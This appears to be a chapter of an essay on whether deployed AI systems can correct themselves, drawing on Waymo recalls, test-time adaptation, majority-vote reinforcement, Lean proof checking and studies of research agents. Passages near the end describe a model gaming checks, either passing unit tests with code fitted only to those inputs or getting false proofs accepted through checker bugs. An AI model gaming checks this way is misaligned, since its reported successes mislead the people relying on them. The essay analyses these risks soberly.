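The cars had a suitable rule for dark signals and followed it thousands of times. They failed largely because they asked people for confirmation too often. Waymo says it introduced these confirmations as a precaution early in the cars' deployment, and that they had worked in smaller power cuts. It responded by sending the whole fleet information about power cuts, so that cars could cross dark junctions "more decisively". This is efficient because one message could replace many separate answers to the same question. However, fewer confirmations also give people fewer chances to catch a wrong decision at a dark junction.

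### Floods, closed lanes and police signals

Most of the failures that led to recalls in 2026 were of the opposite kind. Recalling a driverless car usually means changing its software or where it may drive, which the company can do remotely.

On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo car in San Antonio came to a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph limit. It slowed down but drove into the water, and the flood swept it away (The Washington Times, 2026). Nobody was hurt. On faster roads, the cars "may slow but not stop" after detecting a flooded lane that may be impassable, according to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator that oversees recalls. The car therefore had a warning signal and responded to it, but not strongly enough. The recall covered 3,791 vehicles, according to NHTSA's *ADS Software May Allow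 Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026). As an interim remedy, Waymo tightened its weather limits and updated its maps.

In May, Waymo stopped using freeways in several cities after cars had driven into sections closed for construction. Barmann (2026), in *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall*, quotes a passenger who wrote that the car "blasted through cones" and that he "felt utterly helpless". A recall of 3,871 vehicles followed in June. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) gives the cause as software that wrongly gave priority to other hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. A car that wrongly gave priority to another hazard could have detected the closure and still driven in to avoid that hazard.

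Waymo updated the software and began returning to Bay Area freeways at the end of July, but the problem came back in the autumn. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) cites recall documents that list eight incidents with closed lanes between October 1 and November 6, and three more on November 9. In one case, on November 5, three cars entered an active construction closure on Highway 101, according to *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (Associated Press, 2026). Another car tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were slowing traffic on Interstate 280.

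On November 11, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's cars from the state's freeways. The department cited "recurring incursions" into active construction zones that put workers at risk, according to ABC News' *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026). It noted that the Highway 101 incident had happened despite earlier restrictions and corrective measures. To return, Waymo must show that its cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles, among other things. The company also suspended freeway driving in the rest of the country. It had offered freeway trips in five of its 13 operating areas, according to Aguilar Prieto's *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (2026).

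Later that month, Waymo issued two recalls, each covering 4,488 vehicles. One concerned closed freeway lanes. At the end of November, Waymo still had no lasting remedy for this and was keeping the cars off freeways. The other concerned police officers directing traffic by hand. The cars stopped at an officer's signal but could then enter the junction without permission. This recall applied to software older than an update of September 17, according to 界面新闻's *Waymo在美召回4488辆自动驾驶汽车，因车辆可能无法遵守交警手势停车* (2026).

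The fault with hand signals resembles an earlier one. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes cars that stopped for a school bus with flashing lights and then moved off before the lights went out. In both cases the car recognised a reason to stop and responded correctly at first, but didn't wait until the reason was gone.

In the published descriptions of the flood, the closed lanes and the early departures, the cars went ahead when they should have waited, and none are described as asking a person for help. They appear to have failed to ask, although their logs would be needed to rule out a request that somebody answered wrongly. More staff would have shortened the backlog in San Francisco but would not have helped a car that drove into a closed lane without asking.

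### How far the case supports the argument

The sequence of failures and recalls fits the fifth premise of the argument against self-correction, that people correct these systems only after failures and cannot cover everything. It is also close to what Armstrong calls guided generalisation, since the company and its regulators found the faults and engineers changed the software. The process resembles DAgger on a large scale, because the cars reached situations nobody had prepared them for and people then worked out what the cars should have done. The construction-zone problem returned, which suggests that the summer's correction didn't cover enough of the ways a lane can be closed. But there is no public count of the closed lanes the cars handled correctly, so the eleven incidents don't show how often the cars fail or whether the update made failures rarer.

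The Waymo case is weaker evidence about human labels, because the cars combine learned components with programmed ones and outsiders know the causes only from what the company and the regulators have published. A car could give another hazard priority over a construction zone because of its training examples or because of a rule an engineer wrote. A programmed rule can fail in an unforeseen situation as easily as a learned one.

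The cars' overall safety record also counts in their favour. Rivers cites Waymo's claim that they are involved in 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers. By the end of 2025, the company had reported more than 100 million miles of fully autonomous driving. It also says that the closed-lane incidents in the autumn caused no collisions or injuries. The 95% figure depends on which roads and human drivers the company included in its comparison.

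A low crash rate is compatible with the recalls. People cause many serious crashes in ordinary situations, through speeding, drink or inattention, and a car that avoids those crashes can be much safer on average even if it sometimes misreads a row of cones that almost any driver would understand. The average matters most to a passenger choosing between a driverless taxi and a human driver. But a road worker behind the cones depends on how the car behaves in that one situation, and can't help if the car doesn't request it.

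## Correction that does not come from people

In the Waymo recalls, people found the faults and engineers repaired them. But a deployed system also has sources of information other than people. Even unlabelled inputs show what the new situation looks like, and in some tasks a program can check whether an answer is right. This counts against the fifth premise of the argument against self-correction, which is that people are the only remaining source of correction.

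### Adjusting to unlabelled inputs

*Test-Time Training with Self-Supervision for Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (Sun et al., 2019) describes a method that adjusts a classifier to each photograph before classifying it. The photograph has no label, so the adjustment uses a self-supervised task, one whose correct answers a program can generate from the input itself. The program rotates the photograph by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees, and the network has to predict the angle.

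During training, the network learns to classify pictures and to recognise rotations at the same time. The two tasks share the early layers, with parameters $\theta_e$, and each task has its own final layers, $\theta_m$ for classification and $\theta_s$ for rotation. When a new photograph $x$ arrives, the system changes the shared layers:

$$\theta_e \leftarrow \theta_e - \eta\, \nabla_{\theta_e} L_s(x;\, \theta_e, \theta_s)$$

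Here $L_s$ is the loss on the rotation task and $\eta$ is the size of the step. The system then classifies the photograph with the changed layers.

For a small step, the classification loss $L_m$ changes by about $-\eta\, \nabla L_m \cdot \nabla L_s$, so the step helps if similar changes to the shared layers reduce both losses. In a grainy night photograph, finding the animal's head and legs helps the network tell both which way up the picture is and whether the animal is a cat or a dog. But if the owner mounts the camera sideways, the program treats every sideways picture as upright, and the step may leave classification unchanged or make it worse.

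Sun and colleagues report substantial improvements under distribution shift and no loss of performance on familiar data. They compared their method with a network that had learned both tasks but wasn't updated during use, so the gain came from adapting. In an online version, the system keeps each change and builds on it, which suits a shift that stays the same or changes gradually. *Test-Time Training with Masked Autoencoders* (2022) uses a different self-supervised task, reconstructing hidden parts of the picture. According to the paper, training a model to resist one kind of shift often doesn't help with another, which is a reason to adapt to whatever shift occurs.

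Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Tent*, dispensed with the extra task. Their method adjusts a trained classifier to lower the entropy of its own predictions, which makes it more confident. It works on batches of pictures, through layers that rescale each feature $z$:

$$z' = \gamma\, \frac{z - \mu}{\sigma} + \beta$$

The mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ come from the new batch, so if every night picture is dark, the rescaling removes some of the difference from day pictures. Tent then changes only $\gamma$ and $\beta$, as *A Comprehensive Survey on Test-Time Adaptation under Distribution Shifts* (2023) explains. Changing only these two numbers per feature limits how far the classifier can drift.

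### How adaptation can entrench errors

Tent has no information about which answers are right. With two classes, let $s$ be the cat score minus the dog score, so that the probability of a cat is $p = 1/(1+e^{-s})$. Using natural logarithms, the entropy changes with $s$ at the rate

$$\frac{dH}{ds} = -s\,p\,(1-p).$$

Lowering the entropy therefore raises $s$ when $s$ is positive and lowers it when $s$ is negative. If the classifier labels a photograph "cat" with 60% confidence, lowering the entropy changes the parameters to increase that confidence, whatever animal the photograph shows.

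Tent can still correct errors, because the classifier uses the same parameters for every photograph. Suppose a batch contains 100 grainy photographs of dogs, of which the classifier gets 80 right and narrowly mistakes 20 for cats. The 80 may shift the parameters enough that the classifier labels the other 20 as dogs too. If it had got only 20 right, the same process could have made it get those wrong as well. Entropy also reaches its minimum if the classifier calls every photograph a cat with 100% confidence, so a long run of updates can make the model useless.

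Press and colleagues (2023) measured how often such collapses happen by running adaptive classifiers on a very long stream of corrupted ImageNet pictures. All but one of the leading methods, including some designed to prevent collapse, eventually did worse than a classifier that never adapted. Resetting the classifier to its original parameters at regular intervals did at least as well as the more elaborate methods, but it also erases anything useful the classifier has learned about the new situation.

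*Beyond Model Adaptation at Test Time* (2024) describes how errors can accumulate under entropy minimisation, and cites a finding that adapting to high-entropy pictures can lower accuracy. EATA, the method based on that finding, updates the classifier only on pictures whose entropy is below a threshold. Another method, SAR, favours parameters that can change slightly with little effect on the entropy. A third, AETTA, estimates the adapting classifier's accuracy from how often its predictions change under dropout, so an owner could tell when to stop adapting it.

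EATA's filter excludes uncertain predictions from the update, but not confident errors. If the classifier learned the background rule, it will confidently label a dog on a sofa "cat". Because the prediction has low entropy, the picture passes the filter and the update strengthens the wrong rule.

### Rewarding the majority answer

Language models can adapt in a similar way. Zuo and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, short for "test-time reinforcement learning", have a model answer the same unlabelled question many times and treat the most common answer as the label. In the notation of *TTVS* (2026), a later variant, the label and the reward for answer $a_i$ are

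$$y^{*} = \arg\max_a \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{I}(a_i = a), \qquad r_i = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } a_i = y^{*} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Training then makes rewarded answers more likely. This more than doubled a small mathematics model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for school students.

Part of the gain comes from making the model consistent. If 60% of its answers to a question are right, training can bring that close to 100%, which a majority vote would have achieved without training. But Zuo and colleagues found that the trained model could also beat the original model's majority vote, and came close to a model trained on the correct answers. Training on one question can improve answers to another, which then improves the votes too.

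A wrong label also does less damage when the wrong answers are scattered. Suppose a model gives ten wrong answers to a hard question, three of them identical. The method treats those three as correct and rewards them, but it still correctly gives no reward to the other seven.

The method does harm when the model often gives the same wrong answer. Suppose a model gives one wrong answer 40% of the time, the right answer 30%, and two others 20% and 10%, and that each round of training doubles the odds of the rewarded answer.

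| Round | Popular wrong answer | Right answer | Entropy of the answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 30% | 1.85 bits |
| 1 | 57% | 21% | 1.61 bits |
| 2 | 73% | 14% | 1.24 bits |
| 3 | 84% | 8% | 0.86 bits |

*Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this cycle, in which a popular wrong answer gains a larger share of the votes each round. Semantic entropy also falls. A user who measured it at the start would have seen that the model was unsure, but after three rounds much of that warning is gone, even though the answer is still wrong.

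A vote can also go wrong by chance. If a model gives the right answer 55% of the time and the same wrong answer otherwise, the wrong answer wins the vote 41% of the time with five samples and about 16% of the time with 101. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that other researchers have documented collapses, and that the field lacked a formal account of when majority-vote labels are reliable.

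Several recent fixes use more of the information in the votes. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that a majority vote reduces dozens of answers to one and discards the rest, including correct answers that came second. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) rewards an answer only when agreement is strong, and otherwise uses the votes to rule out unlikely answers. These changes make the method more cautious, but it would still reward a wrong answer that had strong agreement. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* addresses this problem by adding evidence from an external tool, which can override the most popular answer.

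### Rewards from a check

Developers can base the whole reward on a verifier, a procedure outside the model that checks an answer. In reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, the model attempts a problem several times, and a program scores each attempt 1 for passing the check and 0 for failing. A common version then subtracts the group's average from each score. If two of eight attempts pass, the average is 0.25, so training reinforces each success with a weight of 0.75 and discourages each failure with a weight of 0.25.

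Nobody has to show the model how to solve the problem, so its solutions can be better than any a labeller could have written. But the model must sometimes succeed on its own. If all eight attempts in a group fail, each one's score equals the group average, and the model learns nothing from them.

*SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu et al., 2025) compared this kind of training with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which a model learns to imitate worked solutions. One task was a card game in which the model had to combine four cards with arithmetic to make 24. The jack, queen and king all counted as 10 in training but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test, where the instructions explained the new rule. The other task was to find the way through a city, using compass directions in training and "left" and "right" in the test.

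Both kinds of training started from the same model. These results are for the text-only versions of the tasks under the changed rules.

| Task | Starting model | After more imitation | After reinforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Card game | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |

Imitation nearly destroyed the model's ability to navigate under the new rule, while reinforcement improved it. Reinforcement also did better when the pictures changed in the image versions of the tasks. However, the model was first trained by imitation, which the researchers found necessary to make its output format stable enough for reinforcement to work. The gain from reinforcement in the card game was also small.

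The training instructions always stated the same rule, so a model could fit every worked solution without using the instructions, just as the CoinRun agent could score well without looking for the coin. That can't be the whole explanation, because the model trained with reinforcement learning could have ignored the instructions too.

*Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) looks for the cause in the training data. Reinforcement filters its own data, since problems the model always or never solves provide no signal, while imitation uses every example, whatever its difficulty. The paper proposes closing the gap by filtering the examples used for imitation. It also cites evidence that, in fairly small models, imitating a stronger model's solutions can produce better reasoning than reinforcement does. The title of Chu and colleagues' paper is therefore too sweeping. Their experiment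 shows that imitating a narrow set of solutions can ruin performance on a variant of the task, but the choice of examples may matter as much as the training method.

### Proofs that a computer checks

Mathematics provides the clearest evidence against the fifth premise. Lean is a programming language that mathematicians use to write definitions, statements and proofs. Its kernel, a relatively small program, accepts a proof only if every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules of logic. When a step fails, Lean reports where, and a model can rewrite that step and try again without anyone reading the proof.

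When a model revises its answers using only its own judgement, it can change right answers to wrong ones. A system can avoid this by stopping as soon as the proof checker Lean accepts a proof, so that it keeps every success. If each attempt at a theorem has only a 1% chance of working, the chance that at least one of 500 independent attempts works is $1 - 0.99^{500}$, or 99.3%.

On August 1, 2026, OpenAI published ten results, each with a Lean proof, on problems that had been open for at least a decade (noze, *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*). According to the company's description, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, an internal version of the model Astra found the solutions, using computation that would have cost about $2,000 at an existing model's prices. People then prepared the manuscripts with the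 model's help, and the model translated the results into Lean.

Later results included a proof that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can blow up. In December, OpenAI posted six papers on the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. A single space with the topology of a four-dimensional sphere but a different smooth structure is enough to disprove the conjecture. Lean accepted a proof that such a space exists, according to GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026), while the accompanying manuscripts conclude that there are infinitely many.

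Nobody knew the answers to these problems, so no labeller could have supplied them. The models had learned from a great deal of human mathematics, and people had chosen the problems and built the checker. But the checker, rather than a person, tested whether each proof was sound.

### The three withdrawn manuscripts

Without a formal check, errors can get through, as they did in OpenAI's largest release. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts on 372 mathematical problems, and a day later it withdrew three of them because of a sign error (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). The error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts, and the changes included repaired proofs and corrected statements. The mathematician Alex Townsend told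 Retraction Watch that he expected people to find more errors.

About 45% of the manuscripts came with Lean code. The three withdrawn ones did not, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about formal mathematics, so the withdrawals are not evidence that Lean accepts faulty proofs. A formal check would normally expose a sign error that breaks an argument.

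Lean code doesn't guarantee that a manuscript's main result is right, though. Of the 290 theorems in the release that came with code, Xena counts about 38 where the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI presents one manuscript as a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but the accompanying code proves only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI had not presented the code as a complete check. Xena expects the remaining code to pass further tests but notes that in many cases nobody has run them yet.

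### What an accepted proof leaves open

A proof checker compares a proof with a formal statement, but the statement may not match what its author meant. Xena gives the example of Fermat's Last Theorem, which is about positive whole numbers. A short version in Lean states that $a^n + b^n \neq c^n$ for all natural numbers with $n \geq 3$, but Lean's natural numbers include 0, so $a = b = c = 0$ makes the statement false. Lean still accepts it as well-formed, and only an attempt to prove it would fail. A statement that is accidentally too easy to prove is more dangerous, because it may get a valid proof.

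An expert would spot the Fermat mistake immediately, but some statements are very long. The formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, relied on over 10,000 lines of code beyond Lean's standard mathematical library. The company Axiom produced a checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem whose meaning in the proof depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. When Xena's post was published, its writer had not met anyone who had carefully checked all the definitions.

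A formal proof can also differ from the written proof it is meant to translate. In *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) asked a version of GPT-6 to translate a faulty argument into Lean. The theorem was that $p(x) = x^3 - x^2 - x + 1$ is never negative when $x \geq -1$. The written argument wrongly factored the polynomial as $(x-1)(x+1)^2$, which equals −1 at $x = 0$, where the polynomial equals 1. The model used the correct factors, $(x-1)^2(x+1)$, and returned a valid proof.

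This successfully corrected somebody else's error, but it left the written argument as wrong as before. A reader who took the Lean proof as confirmation of the text would have been misled. Bastounis and colleagues found milder mismatches in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes work. In one place, the paper bounds a quantity using four extra derivatives of a function, while the corresponding Lean result needs five. They accept that the Lean code shows the theorem is correct and do not claim that the written proof is wrong, but they argue that people should review the text separately.

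Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* describes an audit of a website's own 26 Lean files, using the four tests that Xena recommends. The tests check whether the formal statement matches the text, whether the code compiles, which axioms it relies on, and whether a second checker agrees. The proofs were sound, and six checkers accepted every file, but people had written 13 statements on the website that claimed more than the files proved.

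### Passing the check without doing the task

The checker can also contain errors. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an unsolved problem about sequences of whole numbers. Lean accepted it because of a bug in its kernel. Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026) that the kernel failed to check certain arguments in a definition, which made it possible to prove a contradiction and, from that, any statement. The developers issued a fix within an hour of receiving a report that isolated the bug.

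An independent checker called Nanoda also accepted the false proof, because the version in use had a different bug. Paulson (2026) writes in *Why is it all in the kernel?* that he knows of no case where an independent checker caught an error that a proof assistant's own kernel had missed. De Moura views independent checking more favourably, because the false proof needed two separate bugs to succeed and Nanoda's developers had already fixed theirs.

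Bugs in a proof checker matter more when a system searches extensively. A system that makes thousands of attempts to prove a true statement may find a rare proof, but if the statement is false, only attempts that exploit a bug can pass. If each attempt had a 1 in 10,000 chance of doing so, 10,000 independent attempts would have a 63% chance of producing at least one accepted false proof. Optimising against a reward model raises the same problem, but people can repair a proof checker more thoroughly because its rules are exact.

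*Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) reports that Lean added four more kernels in October. Under close human supervision, Claude wrote one of them, con-leche, and proved it consistent. The proof rules out programming mistakes in con-leche's checking procedure, but not in the software that runs it. To reduce that risk, the developers had AI translate con-leche into another programming language, so the two versions would be unlikely to share a fault.

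Few checks outside mathematics come close to this standard. A program's tests cover only some of its possible inputs, so a model can pass them with code that works only on those inputs. As with the sofas and the grass, the training evidence fits two rules, writing correct code and writing code that passes the tests. Replacing a human label with an automatic test doesn't determine which rule the model learns.

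### Work that nobody can check automatically

Many tasks have no verifier. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks whose results are easy to verify and its performance on open-ended ones. Most measurements of whether AI can automate AI research use easily verified tasks, which in their view gives an incomplete picture.

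In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave the central questions of two unpublished research papers to agents based on Claude Opus 4.8, one paper per agent. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for using the model, and additional computing for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the agents' papers as they would conference submissions. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the reviewers clearly rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

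The agents had instructions to get AI reviews of their drafts, and none of those reviews recommended acceptance over dozens of rounds of revision. The AI reviews raised many of the problems that the human reviewers later found. The agents responded by adding caveats to their existing findings instead of changing the research. They abandoned their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

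The agents knew that their papers fell short without people pointing out the flaws, but they couldn't turn the criticism into better research. When a proof step fails, a model can see exactly what it has to fix, whereas fixing a paper whose conclusions don't follow from the evidence may require a new experiment or a new question.

The study covered only two papers. The reviewers knew that AI had written the work and may have preferred their own approach. Repeating one project with GPT-5.6 Sol in a different agent system reproduced nearly all the failures. Developers have released stronger models since then, so the scores may be out of date.

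Later measurements also found that models are weaker at tasks that need judgement than at coding. For *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), a report from the evaluation organisation METR, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues tested public models on work relevant to AI research. In METR's original tests, the length of the tasks that the best models could complete, measured by how long people take, had doubled every four months. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities are still improving exponentially but that the gap remains. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

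AI can complete some long and untidy tasks. In *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026), an agent built a simple iPhone app and published it in Apple's App Store. It needed one avoidable intervention from a person, after it forgot where it had stored some login details. The task had many steps, but the agent could tell whether each had worked, and the store would either accept or reject the app.

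Better verifiers may extend automatic correction to more kinds of work. An experiment can test a prediction about a protein, for example, although it takes longer than running a program. Answers to questions of value are harder to verify, because the standard for them is what people want. If Armstrong is right that people have no settled preferences about situations they have never imagined, no such standard exists yet for those situations.
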